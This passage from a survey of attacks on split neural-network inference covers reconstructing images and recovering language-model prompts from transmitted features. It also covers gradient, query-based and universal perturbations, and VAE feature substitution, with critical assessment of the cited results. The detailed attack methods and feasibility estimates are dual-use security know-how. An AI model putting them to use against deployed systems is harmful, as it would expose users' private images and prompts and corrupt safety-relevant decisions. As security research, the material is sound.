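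In the black-box method, the attacker collects pictures with their features and trains a decoder, a network that turns h back into x. The attacker does not need the weights of g, and after training, reconstructing each picture takes only one pass through the decoder. The results are blurry because, as Perera and colleagues explain, a decoder trained to minimise the squared error in each pixel returns roughly the average of all the pictures that fit h.

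Newer methods add a network that has learned what realistic pictures look like. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, the attacker is again the server and knows the weights of both parts. It uses StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, to search for a face whose features match h. The search, called progressive feature optimisation (PFO), first adjusts the generator's input and then the output of one internal block after another. The early blocks control a face's overall appearance and the later ones its details.

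The main experiment reconstructed 64 × 64-pixel face photographs from the features of a ResNet-18 split at each of three successive points. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which rises as pixel error falls. At 33 dB, the typical error is about 2% of the brightness range, and at 22 dB it is about 8%.

| Method | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|
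| 2019 search, weights known | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| 2019 decoder, weights not needed | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| PFO, weights known | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| PFO, weights unknown | 19.3 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

PFO's large advantage at the early cut depends on knowing the weights. Without them, it works by trial and error, and it did worse than the 2019 decoder at all three cuts. An eavesdropper who has copied the weights from a camera of the same model could use PFO as effectively as the server can. One who has only pictures paired with their features would do better with a decoder.

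Larger pictures were harder to reconstruct. For 224 × 224 faces, a deeper network and a generator trained on a different collection of faces, the PSNR was 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0 dB. The study measured only how closely the reconstruction matched the original, not whether a face-recognition system would identify the person. This matters because a face generator produces a convincing face even when it is the wrong person's.

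Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, consider an attacker closer to an eavesdropper. The attacker may be someone who intercepts the features or a curious server, and doesn't know the weights. In their method, FIA-Flow, one network converts h into the latent code of a VAE, and a second, based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, corrects that code before the VAE turns it into a picture. They trained both networks on 4,096 ImageNet pictures paired with their features.

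To check what the reconstructions showed, Ren and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 classifier assigned them to the original picture's correct class. The rates were 71.3%, 71.0% and 69.8% for features from the first three of ResNet-50's four stages, and 36.8% for features from the last. A vision-language model also compared descriptions of the original and the reconstruction. For the last stage, it found the same main object in only 18% of cases.

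When FIA-Flow was trained on only 128 pairs, the classifier still recognised 27.7% of its reconstructions from the last stage. The attacker's pictures also don't have to closely resemble the victim's. Ren and colleagues trained the method on ImageNet and tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. By the looser of two criteria, an object detector's results on the reconstructions agreed with those on the originals for 69% of objects. An eavesdropper still has to obtain the pairs, but 128 is far fewer than the 5,000 that Rossolini and colleagues used. Anyone who can show 128 pictures to a camera of the same model and record its messages can collect them.

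Perera and colleagues (November 2026) present inversion mainly as a service that the server could offer, for instance to let a guard see what triggered an alarm, but they acknowledge that the same method works as an attack. Like FIA-Flow, it needs only pairs, and they used 68,410 of them. Training for one of the networks took 56 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip. The method first uses h to estimate the most likely latent code and the uncertainty in each part of it. It then draws a code at random from the range these estimates define and refines it, using h throughout.

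Perera and colleagues tested their reconstruction method on five recent networks with pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, gave the reconstruction the same label as the original in 79 to 81% of cases. The PSNR was only 20 to 22 dB, slightly below that of the one-step version of FIA-Flow. They accept this because minimizing pixel error produces a blurry average of the possible pictures, and a sharp picture is more useful to people and vision programs.

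The method makes its pictures sharp by inventing any detail that h does not determine, so two runs on the same features give different pictures. An eavesdropper may therefore be able to rely on a reconstruction for the presence of a parked lorry but not for its number plate.

To make inversion harder, some systems alter the features before sending them. Yang and colleagues examined several such defences, including adding random noise and randomly deleting values, and found that they left usable traces of the picture. Their attack trains an extra network to turn the altered features back into clean ones before decoding, and they report a 74.2% improvement over the basic decoder.

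The newer attacks also withstand some of these defences. DISCO, which blanks out some feature channels, reduced PFO's result at the early cut only from 33.1 to 31.2 dB. NoPeek, which trains the network to keep less information about the picture in its features, reduced it to 22.4 dB. NoPeek combined with random noise was less effective against FIA-Flow. The classifier still recognised 62.2% of the reconstructions from ResNet-50's first stage, compared with 71.3% without a defence.

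In one comparison, heavy compression hid the original images better than DISCO did, although compression is meant to save bandwidth. Perera and colleagues ran an object-outlining program on the original images and on the reconstructions, then scored how closely the results matched. For the network ConvNeXt, the score was 65.9 with unaltered features, 60.2 with DISCO and 37.7 with JPEG compression at a very low quality setting. JPEG also reduced the network's accuracy on its own task by less, 0.8 percentage points compared with 2.0 for DISCO. The comparison covers only one network and one setting for each technique, and even the compressed features revealed a good deal about the images.

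### Recovering prompts from split language models

Text is easier to recover than pictures in one respect, because it consists of tokens from a fixed list and a guess is either exactly right or wrong. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studies systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each run some layers of a language model. The attacker is one of these volunteers, and so is a server rather than an eavesdropper on the link. The attacker receives the features of other people's prompts, doesn't alter them, and can submit new prompts to see what features those produce.

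A language model sends one block of numbers per token. The block for the fifth token depends on all five tokens, but Luo and colleagues found that the latest token matters far more than the earlier ones, which makes it easier to recover the tokens one by one. They compared a sentence about a dog on the floor with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the features differed greatly at the word that had changed and only slightly at the words after it. Features for the same token therefore form a cluster, wherever in a text the token appears.

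The attacker can recover a prompt by classifying each token separately. The attacker first submits known text, pairs each block of features with its token, and trains a small network to identify the token from its features. An error on one token doesn't affect the others, and the length of the prompt makes no difference.

Luo and colleagues tested three attackers on four models, among them Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5:

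- An attacker with unlimited queries and text of the same kind as the victim's recovered over 90% of tokens at every depth they tested.
- An attacker with unlimited queries but a different kind of text ran into tokens that the classifier had never seen. With GPT-2, accuracy fell from 98% on Wikipedia text to 61% on questions from another collection. After the attacker submitted random sequences ending in each missing token, accuracy typically returned to over 90%.
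- An attacker with no text and as little as one query per token in the model's vocabulary recovered more than half of the tokens from early layers, but far fewer from late ones.

The 90% figure does not hold for every kind of prompt. On prompts containing invented personal details such as names and dates, the attacker with a different kind of text recovered 92% of Llama-3.2's tokens after the first layer and 81% after the last, which is still enough to read most of a message. In one example from the last layer, the attacker recovered a date intact twice.

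A phone with little computing power would run only the earliest layers, so the split would fall where recovery works best. Wu and colleagues split Llama-3.1-8B after its first layer in their timing experiments. Luo and colleagues did not test that model, but they recovered nine in ten tokens from its close relative Llama-3.2 at the same depth.

An eavesdropper on the link could probably do as well as the volunteer if the split model is published. The attack needs pairs of tokens and features, and anyone can download Llama-3.2 and generate these pairs without querying the victim's system. A retrained model would be harder to attack this way because its features would no longer exactly match those of the public version.

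## Small changes to the transmitted features

An attacker who can change messages as well as read them must choose which numbers in h to change and whether to raise or lower them. Random changes work poorly, since VGG19 kept most of its accuracy even under severe noise. A calculated change of the same size can do far more damage. If the attacker knows the weights of the local part f, they can use calculus to compute the change directly. Otherwise, they can search for an effective change by sending altered features and watching the replies.

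### Following the gradient

The attacker first needs a measure of how wrong the answer is. The usual choice is the loss that engineers minimise when they train a classifier:

L(h) = −log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the local part assigns to the correct class y when it receives h. The loss is close to zero when p(y) is near 1, and large when p(y) is near 0.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises and the others stay the same. Software computes all the entries in one backward pass through f, as it does in training. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the mobile part g, because the device has already computed h. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct class either, because they can run f on the intercepted features to find the class the network would have chosen, then push the answer away from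 it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, uses an l∞ budget and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

h′ = h + ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function turns every positive entry into +1 and every negative entry into −1.

### An example with four features

Suppose the device sends h = (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), and the local part is a single linear layer with two classes:

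truck score = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃

tree score = h₁ + 3h₂ + h₄

The truck score is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.4 and the tree score is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.1, so the answer is "truck", which is correct. Truck's lead is

h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ − h₄ = 0.3

and the loss rises as this lead shrinks. The attacker should therefore lower h₁ and h₃ and raise h₂ and h₄. With ε = 0.1, one step gives h′ = (0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5). The truck score falls to 2.2, the tree score rises to 2.4, and the answer becomes "tree".

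The step reduced the lead by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so any ε above 0.06 would have been enough. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four features up or down by 0.1, only this one makes "tree" win, and three others produce a tie.

The advantage of a gradient step over a random change grows with the number of features. If a linear layer gives t features weights of equal size, a gradient step changes the lead in proportion to t. A random change of the same size typically changes it in proportion to √t, because most effects cancel out. With 100,352 features, the gradient step would be about 317 times as strong. Real networks are not linear and don't weight features equally, but the same effect lets many tiny changes add up to a wrong answer.

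### Repeating the step

In a real network the gradient changes as h moves, so one large step can go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

hₜ₊₁ = Π(hₜ + α · sign(∇L(hₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a feature more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest value within ε. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from h itself, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

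Under an l2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and Π shortens δ if δ is longer than σ. The step in the example had an l2 length of 0.2. An l2 step of the same length would raise h₂ by about 0.15 and move the other three features by about 0.08 each. It would reduce truck's lead by 0.53 instead of 0.50, because it makes the largest change to h₂, which affects the lead most.

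### Searching without the weights

An attacker who sees the scores for all classes can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the scores change. In the example, raising h₂ by 0.01 changes the scores from 2.40 and 2.10 to 2.41 and 2.13. Truck's lead falls by 0.02, so its rate of change is −2, which is the weight of h₂ in the formula for the lead. The attacker can recover the whole gradient with one query for the original features and one for each altered feature.

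For VGG19's features this would take 100,353 queries. Natural Evolutionary Search (NES), a score-based attack, therefore changes all the features at once. It draws random directions u₁ to uₙ, sends two altered messages for each, and averages:

estimated gradient = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · [L(h + s·uᵢ) − L(h − s·uᵢ)] / 2s

where s is a small step. Directions that raise the loss count positively and those that lower it count negatively. The estimate is rough, but an attacker can use it in place of the true gradient. N-Attack instead learns a probability distribution around h from which random draws are likely to cause a wrong answer. Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It adds a square patch at a random position and keeps the patch if the scores move in the right direction.

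Decision-based attacks need only the winning class. Most small changes to h leave the class the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker can instead start from features that already give a wrong answer and move them towards h while the answer stays wrong. In the example, the attacker might start with (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6), recorded when the camera was pointed at a tree. The answer is still "tree" at half and at a quarter of the way from h towards this message. The class boundary is an eighth of the way from h, where no feature has changed by more than 0.075. Evolutionary Attack, Sign-OPT and Triangle Attack differ in how they move along the boundary to find a point closer to h.

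An attacker who can replace h could send the starting message without running the search. The search only makes the change to h smaller, which is worth the effort if the receiving machine checks how much the features have changed.

### Two budgets that share a symbol

Zhang and colleagues use ε for the largest single change under l∞ and for the mean squared change under l2. Under l2, the limit σ on the length of δ therefore satisfies

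σ² = ε × t

where t is the number of features. For the 100,352 features of VGG19 cut at layer 20, ε = 0.01 gives these limits:

- Under l∞, the l2 length of δ is at most 0.01 × √100,352 ≈ 3.2.
- Under l2, the length may reach √(0.01 × 100,352) ≈ 31.7, and the attacker may spend all of it on a single feature.

The l2 limit is longer by a factor of 1/√ε, which is 10 at ε = 0.01 and about 18 at ε = 0.003.

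Equal ε is an awkward basis for comparing changes to features with changes to pictures, because the l2 limit depends on how many numbers the input has. At ε = 0.01, the change can have an l2 length of up to 38.8 for a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 numbers, but only 4.8 for a bottleneck that sends 2,352 numbers.

The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the features. If an engineer halves every feature before sending it and doubles it on arrival, the network produces the same outputs as before, but a change of 0.01 on the link becomes 0.02 inside the local part. The network would then look easier to attack at the same ε. Pictures have a fixed brightness range, but the scale of features depends on training and on how the engineer packs the data.

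### Ten attacks on pictures and on features

Zhang and colleagues ran ten attacks on their 1,000 ImageNet pictures and on the pictures' features, then compared the success rates. They used six architectures: VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a bottleneck. Except when studying depth, they split the network after the third of its five blocks of layers.

| Access | Attacks | Norm |
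|---|---|---|
| Weights | FGSM, BIM, MIM | l∞ |
| Weights | PGD | l∞ and l2 |
| Scores for all classes | NES, N-Attack, Square Attack | l∞ |
| Winning class | Evolutionary Attack, Sign-OPT, Triangle Attack | l2 |

For ResNet152 with a bottleneck and ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded more often on pictures than on features. Zhang and colleagues give the average gap as 57.49% and the gap for Triangle Attack as 88%. These must be percentage points, because elsewhere they report a fall in accuracy from 77.47% to 70.01% as 7.46%, and the difference between 20.78% and 0.45% as 20.33%. They also use 88% both for how much higher the success rate was on pictures and for how much lower it was on features, which couldn't both be true if 88% were a ratio.

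Since no success rate can exceed 100%, Triangle Attack must have succeeded on at most 12% of the feature sets. The average success rate for all ten attacks on features was at most 42.5%.

A second comparison covered all six architectures at ε = 0.003, with PGD, N-Attack and Triangle Attack. The average gap was 58.33 points, and for VGG16 with a bottleneck it was 87.8. According to Zhang and colleagues, differences between devices and random seeds could shift a success rate by 2 or 3 points, far too little to explain these gaps.

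The averages hide a large difference between attacks that use the weights and attacks that don't. The table gives success rates for two networks without a bottleneck, split after the third block.

| Network and ε | PGD, picture | PGD, features | Square, picture | Square, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 3.4% |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 20.0% |
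| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 43.1% | 36.4% | 3.7% |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 94.7% | 21.9% |

Features were much harder to attack than pictures at the smaller budget, but at the larger one PGD succeeded on nearly all feature sets, and the gap for ResNet152 shrank to less than one point. Square Attack was weak on features at both budgets. An attacker on an unprotected link can choose a larger ε, so sending features instead of pictures offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights.

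Square Attack, Evolutionary Attack and Triangle Attack had the lowest success rates on the features of ResNet152 with a bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks searching only a small part of the space of possible changes in order to use fewer queries. This approach suits images, where a square patch covers neighbouring pixels and Triangle Attack can work with a limited set of frequencies, but it may suit features less well. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to using attacks designed for images, and a black-box search designed for features could do better.

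Two other results, both from ResNet152 with a bottleneck, are also hard to reconcile. In the outlier experiment, PGD with ε = 0.01 left only 0.45% of feature sets correctly classified. MIM, a similar white-box attack, succeeded on only 79.5% of feature sets from the 12-channel version, even with three times the budget. The first test used five classes and the second a general sample of ImageNet, which might explain some of the difference. In either case, an attacker with the weights would succeed on most messages.

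### What each attack needs on a real link

The gradient attacks require a fast computer near the link and the weights of the local part, which an attacker might copy from a device that stores the complete network. They don't require replies or extra messages. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through f, or roughly twice the time of an ordinary inference. Kang and colleagues timed all of AlexNet at 6 milliseconds on a server's graphics chip in 2017. A step on that hardware would take at most about 12 milliseconds, and 20 steps of PGD about a quarter of a second. A 12-millisecond delay could pass for a slow network, but a system that steers a vehicle might detect a delay of a quarter of a second. Newer chips shorten both delays.

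Quantization makes small changes harder in practice. If the device sends each feature as an 8-bit index, the attacker can only replace one index with another, so the smallest change is one quantization step. For features that range from 0 to 10, that step is about 0.04. A perturbation of 0.01 per feature, as in many of the experiments, could not be encoded, so the attacker would have to make larger changes to fewer features.

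Score-based attacks need replies that contain all the scores, but many services return only the winning class. These attacks are also slow. Sending VGG19's features once over LTE takes almost half a second at the speed Kang and colleagues measured, so 1,000 queries would take about eight minutes. Even over a gigabit cable beside the server, the transfers alone would take about three seconds. By then the server would have timed out waiting for the original message, and its log would contain 1,000 nearly identical requests. Decision-based attacks face the same delays and get less information from each reply.

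An attacker could run the search in advance on an identical system, but the resulting δ fits one particular h. That δ might still work if a fixed camera films a still scene, so that the next messages nearly match the recorded one. For a camera on a moving car, δ would be out of date before the search ended.

None of the ten attacks is available to the attacker that Yousefi and Debroy assume, who has only the features.

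A universal perturbation avoids the time limit. It is a single δ that causes wrong answers for most inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to every message. To find one for h, an attacker with the weights of f would maximise the average loss over a collection of recorded features:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(hᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ σ

An attacker can find a universal perturbation δ, one that is added to every message, without any pictures, because an eavesdropper can collect the features from the link. Adding δ to a message takes almost no time. However, a universal δ can't exploit the details of any one message's features h, so it would be weaker than a perturbation computed for each message. None of the ten attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared is universal, so their success rates don't indicate how much weaker it would be.

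### An attacker who has only the early layers

A camera is easier to steal than a server. If the camera stores only its own part of the network, the thief obtains the weights of g but not those of f. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues study this attacker in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (2024; revised journal version 2026). In their setting, the server doesn't return its answers to the device, and the attacker doesn't know the full list of classes. Their attack adds a universal perturbation to the picture x instead of changing h directly, so the mobile part itself computes the misleading features.

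Without f, the attacker can't calculate the loss at the output. The untargeted version of the attack instead tries to make the features of the altered picture as different as possible from those of the original:

minimise the average of cos(g(x + δ), g(x)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The attacker applies this goal to several layers of the mobile part at once, scaling the gradients so that no layer dominates.

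In the targeted version, the attacker tries to make the network predict a chosen class. For each of these layers, the attacker trains a small classifier to distinguish 50 pictures of that class from 1,000 other pictures, then adjusts δ until all the classifiers assign the altered pictures to the chosen class. The attacker only needs to know that the 1,000 other pictures don't belong to that class.

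Rossolini and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, usually limiting changes to 10 or 16 levels out of 255 per colour value. They cut four networks at four depths. For comparison, they also tested an attacker who had none of the target's weights and computed the perturbation on a stand-in, a different public network. The table gives the results for the shallowest and deepest cuts, and for the best of three stand-ins. The chosen class was "brain coral".

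| Network | Accuracy left: first quarter known | Accuracy left: best stand-in | Chosen class: first quarter known | Chosen class: all but the final classifier known | Chosen class: best stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 67.7% | 34.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 0.1% | 90.2% | 59.9% |
| VGG16 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 80.4% | 66.1% |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 74.5% | 36.8% |

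The first two columns of results are for untargeted attacks, in which low accuracy means success. An attacker who knew a quarter of the network could reduce accuracy to less than 1% on three of the four networks. For Wide-ResNet101, the deepest of the four, knowing the early layers helped the attacker no more than using the best stand-in.

Making the network give a particular wrong answer was much harder. When the attacker knew only the first quarter of the network, three of the networks gave the chosen class about as often as chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 equally common classes. The stand-in network worked far better, since it includes a complete path from picture to class. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer may therefore gain more from a similar public network than from the stolen early layers of the real one.

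Some wrong answers were much more common than others. In the first version of the paper, Rossolini and colleagues used the first quarter of MobileNetV2 to compute perturbations meant to make the network answer "tench", a fish. The most common answer became "window screen". Without an attack, even the most common class came up only about ten times in 5,000 pictures. Early layers respond to fine detail, and the perturbations computed from them consist mostly of fine patterns, which may be why the network labelled so many pictures as a window screen, which is a fine mesh.

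The attack worked almost as well when some of the attacker's pictures came from a different collection than the victim's. When Rossolini and colleagues used small CIFAR-10 pictures for the 1,000 examples of other classes, ResNet50's accuracy under an attack aimed at "tench" was 21.6%, compared with 19.5% when all the pictures came from ImageNet. Both attacks used the first quarter of the network and changes of up to 16 levels. With the same limit on changes and the same chosen class, the transformer ViT-B kept 55.4% accuracy, compared with 76.1% under random noise of that size.

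Adversarial training, which includes perturbed pictures in the training data, helped somewhat. Rossolini and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 with universal perturbations of up to 8 levels, then attacked it with perturbations of up to 16. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.3%. Attacks based on the first quarter of the network reduced this to between 40% and 69%, depending on the chosen class, and attacks based on all but the final classifier reduced it to between 10% and 39%. Since the attack's perturbation limit was twice the one used in training, the test doesn't show how well the defence works against perturbations of the size it was trained on.

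An attacker on the link can move the features a long way without g. Sending −h instead of h would give a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible, although any check would easily flag such features. A stolen mobile part could help the attacker make a subtler change. The attacker could run its own pictures through it with and without δ, calculate the average shift that δ causes in the features, and add that shift to h in transit. The result might look more like the features of a real picture than an arbitrary change would. Rossolini and colleagues altered only pictures, so the success rate of such a shift on the link is unknown.

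## Replacing the features with generated ones

Yousefi and colleagues designed AdVAR-DNN for an attacker who has only a set of recorded features. The attacker trains a generator on them and uses it to replace h with features that resemble those of a different picture, rather than changing h slightly.

### Training the generator

The generator is a VAE. For features of 14 × 14 × 512, its encoder reduces the 100,352 numbers to 1,000 and then to a code of 32. The encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of the 32 numbers, and the VAE draws the code z at random from the distributions they define. The decoder then turns z back into 100,352 numbers. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

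mean squared error between h and the rebuilt features

½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

The first makes the rebuilt features resemble the originals. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. It pulls the codes of all messages into one region, so a point between two codes usually decodes to plausible features.

The decoder's last step, a sigmoid function, keeps every output between 0 and 1. Features in VGG19 can be larger than 1, so the attacker has to rescale them before training and reverse the scaling on the decoder's outputs before sending them.

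### Mixing two codes

When a new message h arrives, the attacker encodes it to obtain its code z_o and picks a target code z_t, which belongs to another recorded message. The attacker then mixes the two:

z = (1 − α)z_o + αz_t

and sends the decoded result instead of h. The attack strength α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the codes had only two numbers, with z_o = (1.2, −0.4) for a truck and z_t = (−0.8, 0.6) for a tree. At α = 0.25 the mixture is (0.7, −0.15), still closer to the truck, and at α = 0.5 it is (0.2, 0.1), halfway between them.

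At α = 1 the mixture is z_t, so nothing from the intercepted message remains. The local part receives a reconstruction of the target, which the attacker could have prepared in advance. Most of the main results come from this setting.

Yousefi and colleagues first tried the idea on pictures of printed characters. They moved each picture's code to one of the ten most distant codes, added noise and decoded the result, which turned some digits into visibly different ones. They also compared the straight-line mixture with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the codes. For VGG19 cut at layer 20, the straight line gave more confident answers and more errors at low α. Both methods caused almost complete misclassification at α = 0.8.

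### Why the attack needs neither weights nor a norm limit

Unlike a gradient attack, AdVAR-DNN relies on f working normally. If the decoded features resemble those of a tree, f should answer "tree". The attacker needs to know what genuine features look like, which the recordings show, but not how f reaches its answer.

A norm limit would serve no purpose here, because the local machine never sees the original h and can't measure the difference.

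For the same reason, a high α probably doesn't make the attack easier to notice, contrary to what Yousefi and colleagues suggest. A message decoded at α = 1 comes from the code of a real recording, while one decoded at α = 0.5 comes from a point between two recordings and may look less natural. A high α would stand out mainly if the receiver compared successive video frames and noticed a sudden jump.

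The attack is also fast enough for a live link. With the layer sizes given above, the VAE has about 200 million weights, and one pass takes about 200 million multiplications, compared with roughly 20 billion for VGG19.

### Why the wrong answer should be confident

Confidence is the probability that the local machine assigns to the winning class. An attacker who sends nonsense could cause plenty of wrong answers, but many might have confidence low enough to trigger the alarm that Yousefi and colleagues assume the system has. A high-confidence error does not trigger the alarm, and the system may act on it immediately.

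Sagduyu and colleagues trained their malicious relay for the opposite goal. Their untargeted attack maximises entropy, which is highest when the classifier assigns all classes equal probability, and adds a term that pushes the classifier away from the answer it would give without the attack. A confidence check could catch many of the resulting answers. The relay's perturbation network has only 51,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the VAE.

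Six examples for VGG19 cut at layer 20 show how AdVAR-DNN affects the class and confidence.

| Unaltered features | Features passed through the VAE | Features altered by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 0.73 | Human, 0.59 | Keyboard, 0.34 |
| Bridge, 0.99 | Bridge, 0.99 | Rocket, 0.79 |
| Orchid, 0.43 | Rose, 0.78 | Skyscraper, 0.96 |
| Truck, 0.97 | Truck, 0.52 | Trout, 0.45 |
| Elephant, 0.74 | Elephant, 0.99 | Orange, 0.71 |
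| Lizard, 0.96 | Lizard, 0.49 | Couch, 0.42 |

An alarm set at 0.5 would catch three of the six attacks, but it would also reject the genuine orchid. The larger test favours the attacker more, with average confidence reaching 0.9879 at α = 1 for this cut point.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Yousefi and colleagues took pre-trained versions of AlexNet, VGG19 and MobileNet and retrained them on CIFAR-100. They cut each network at four points and trained a separate VAE for each cut on features from 50,000 pictures. They attacked features from CIFAR-100's test pictures. The table gives the accuracy without the VAE, with the VAE but no mixing, and with the full attack.

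| Network and cut point | Without VAE | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 77.97% | 13% | 3% |
| AlexNet, layer 6 | 77.97% | 44% | 1% |
| AlexNet, layer 8 | 77.97% | 36% | 0% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 77.97% | 41% | 0% |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19% | 1% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.06% | 42.45% |
| VGG19, layer 18 | 82.2% | 67% | 0% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78% | 0% |
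| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 69.4% | 4% | 0% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0% |
| MobileNet, layer 63 | 69.4% | 7.84% | 1% |

At full strength, the attack reduced accuracy to 3% or less at 11 of the 12 cut points. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deeper cuts are more vulnerable, whereas Zhang and colleagues found them less vulnerable to small perturbations.

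Nearly all the results under attack are whole percentages, which would be unlikely if they were measured on 10,000 test pictures. They may come from samples of about 100. In that case, values near 50% are uncertain by about ten percentage points, and the difference between 0% and 1% is too small to be meaningful.

### How much damage the VAE does by itself

At α = 0 the attacker is trying to reproduce the original message, so every additional error comes from poor reconstruction. At eight of the 12 cut points, the VAE alone reduced accuracy more than the mixing that followed. For MobileNet cut at layer 20, the VAE accounted for 67.4 of the 68.4 percentage points lost. Only the results for VGG19 cut at layers 18 and 20 isolate the effect of mixing fairly well, because most answers there were still right before the attacker mixed in another code.

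The reported success rates hide this problem. Yousefi and colleagues state that they measure the drop in accuracy from α = 0. For MobileNet cut at layer 20, accuracy falls from 2% at that baseline to 1%, which is a success rate of 50%. Yet they report more than 90% for every MobileNet cut point at any α above 0.6. The rate for layer 20 can be that high only if the drop is measured from the clean accuracy of 69.4%.

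The 2026 paper by Yousefi and Debroy makes the baseline clearer, because it lists success rates for an attack of zero strength.

| Network and cut point | Success at zero strength | Success at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 83.33% | 96.15% |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 76.89% | 98.78% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 97.12% | 98.56% |

The first entry equals (77.97 − 13)/77.97, the share of clean accuracy lost to the VAE before any attack begins. The other two entries in that column follow the same pattern. By this measure, an attacker who sent random numbers to MobileNet would also score about 98.6%, because the network would be right about 1% of the time by chance.

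These reconstruction errors undermine the claim that the attack is hard to notice. Yousefi and colleagues report very low confidence for MobileNet even at α = 0 and concede that an anomaly detector might catch these messages. They describe the attack on MobileNet as more suited to brute force than to stealth.

Poor reconstruction also takes away the attacker's control over which wrong answer the network gives. Accuracy at α = 0 is the share of rebuilt messages that the network still assigns to the correct class. If an attacker picks a recording of a keyboard as the target and sets α = 1, this share roughly estimates how often the answer will be "keyboard". The share is 78% for VGG19 cut at layer 20, but 13% for AlexNet cut at layer 3 and 2% for MobileNet cut at layer 20.

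Yousefi and colleagues attribute the poor results at AlexNet's early cut to low-level features, which are hard to compress into a useful code. The VAE must compress 139,968 numbers there into a short code. The test pictures may even have made compression too easy. CIFAR-100 pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, but the feature sizes match networks that take pictures of about 224 × 224, so the pictures must have been enlarged. Features of detailed photographs would probably be harder to compress.

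### The exception at layer 16

VGG19 cut at layer 16 still gave 42.45% correct answers at full strength (α = 1), only 7.6 points fewer than at α = 0. This layer is unlikely to be resisting the attack, because at α = 1 the message contains no information about the original picture from which the network could recover the right class. With random targets from 100 equally common classes, about 1% of the answers should be correct.

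Either the targets in this test often belonged to the same class as the originals, or the test did not follow the formula. Yousefi and colleagues don't explain the result, and it is poor evidence that cutting VGG19 at layer 16 would protect a system.

### Collecting the data and training a VAE for each cut

The attacker needs far fewer recordings than the 50,000 in the main experiment. For VGG19 cut at layer 20, confidence in the wrong answers rose sharply up to about 2,000 recordings and changed little after that. Those 2,000 recordings take up 0.8 GB. A camera that sends one picture per second would supply them in 33 minutes, though a camera pointed at a quiet car park would take longer to supply recordings as varied.

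The figure of 2,000 comes from the cut point where the VAE worked best, and it reflects confidence more than reconstruction quality. More recordings might not help when AlexNet is cut at layer 3, where a VAE trained on all 50,000 did badly.

Each VAE works for only one network and one cut point, so the 12 cuts required 12 VAEs. If the hidden layer still has 1,000 numbers, a VAE for VGG19 cut at layer 12 has about 800 million weights, which take up 3.2 GB.

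A system that moves its cut point makes the attack harder. The attacker has to collect enough messages for every cut in use and recognise which cut produced each new message, either by clustering or by reading the cut-point field if the link exposes it. The experiments always paired the features with the right VAE, so the effect of choosing the wrong one is unknown.

### Steering the message towards a chosen meaning

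AdVAR-DNN's attacker can't easily tell which recordings show a keyboard. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) describes attackers who state the desired result in words. In this system, the receiver turns a short code back into a picture. The attacker has the encoder and decoder, which are publicly known and the same on all devices.

The first attack uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds noise to the intercepted code, has the model remove it guided by a text prompt such as "a photo of a tiger", and sends the result instead.

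The second attack needs no separate generator. The attacker decodes the intercepted code into a picture and uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the text. The attacker then follows the gradient of that score back through the decoder, changes the code slightly, and repeats the process. This is a white-box attack with no fixed budget.

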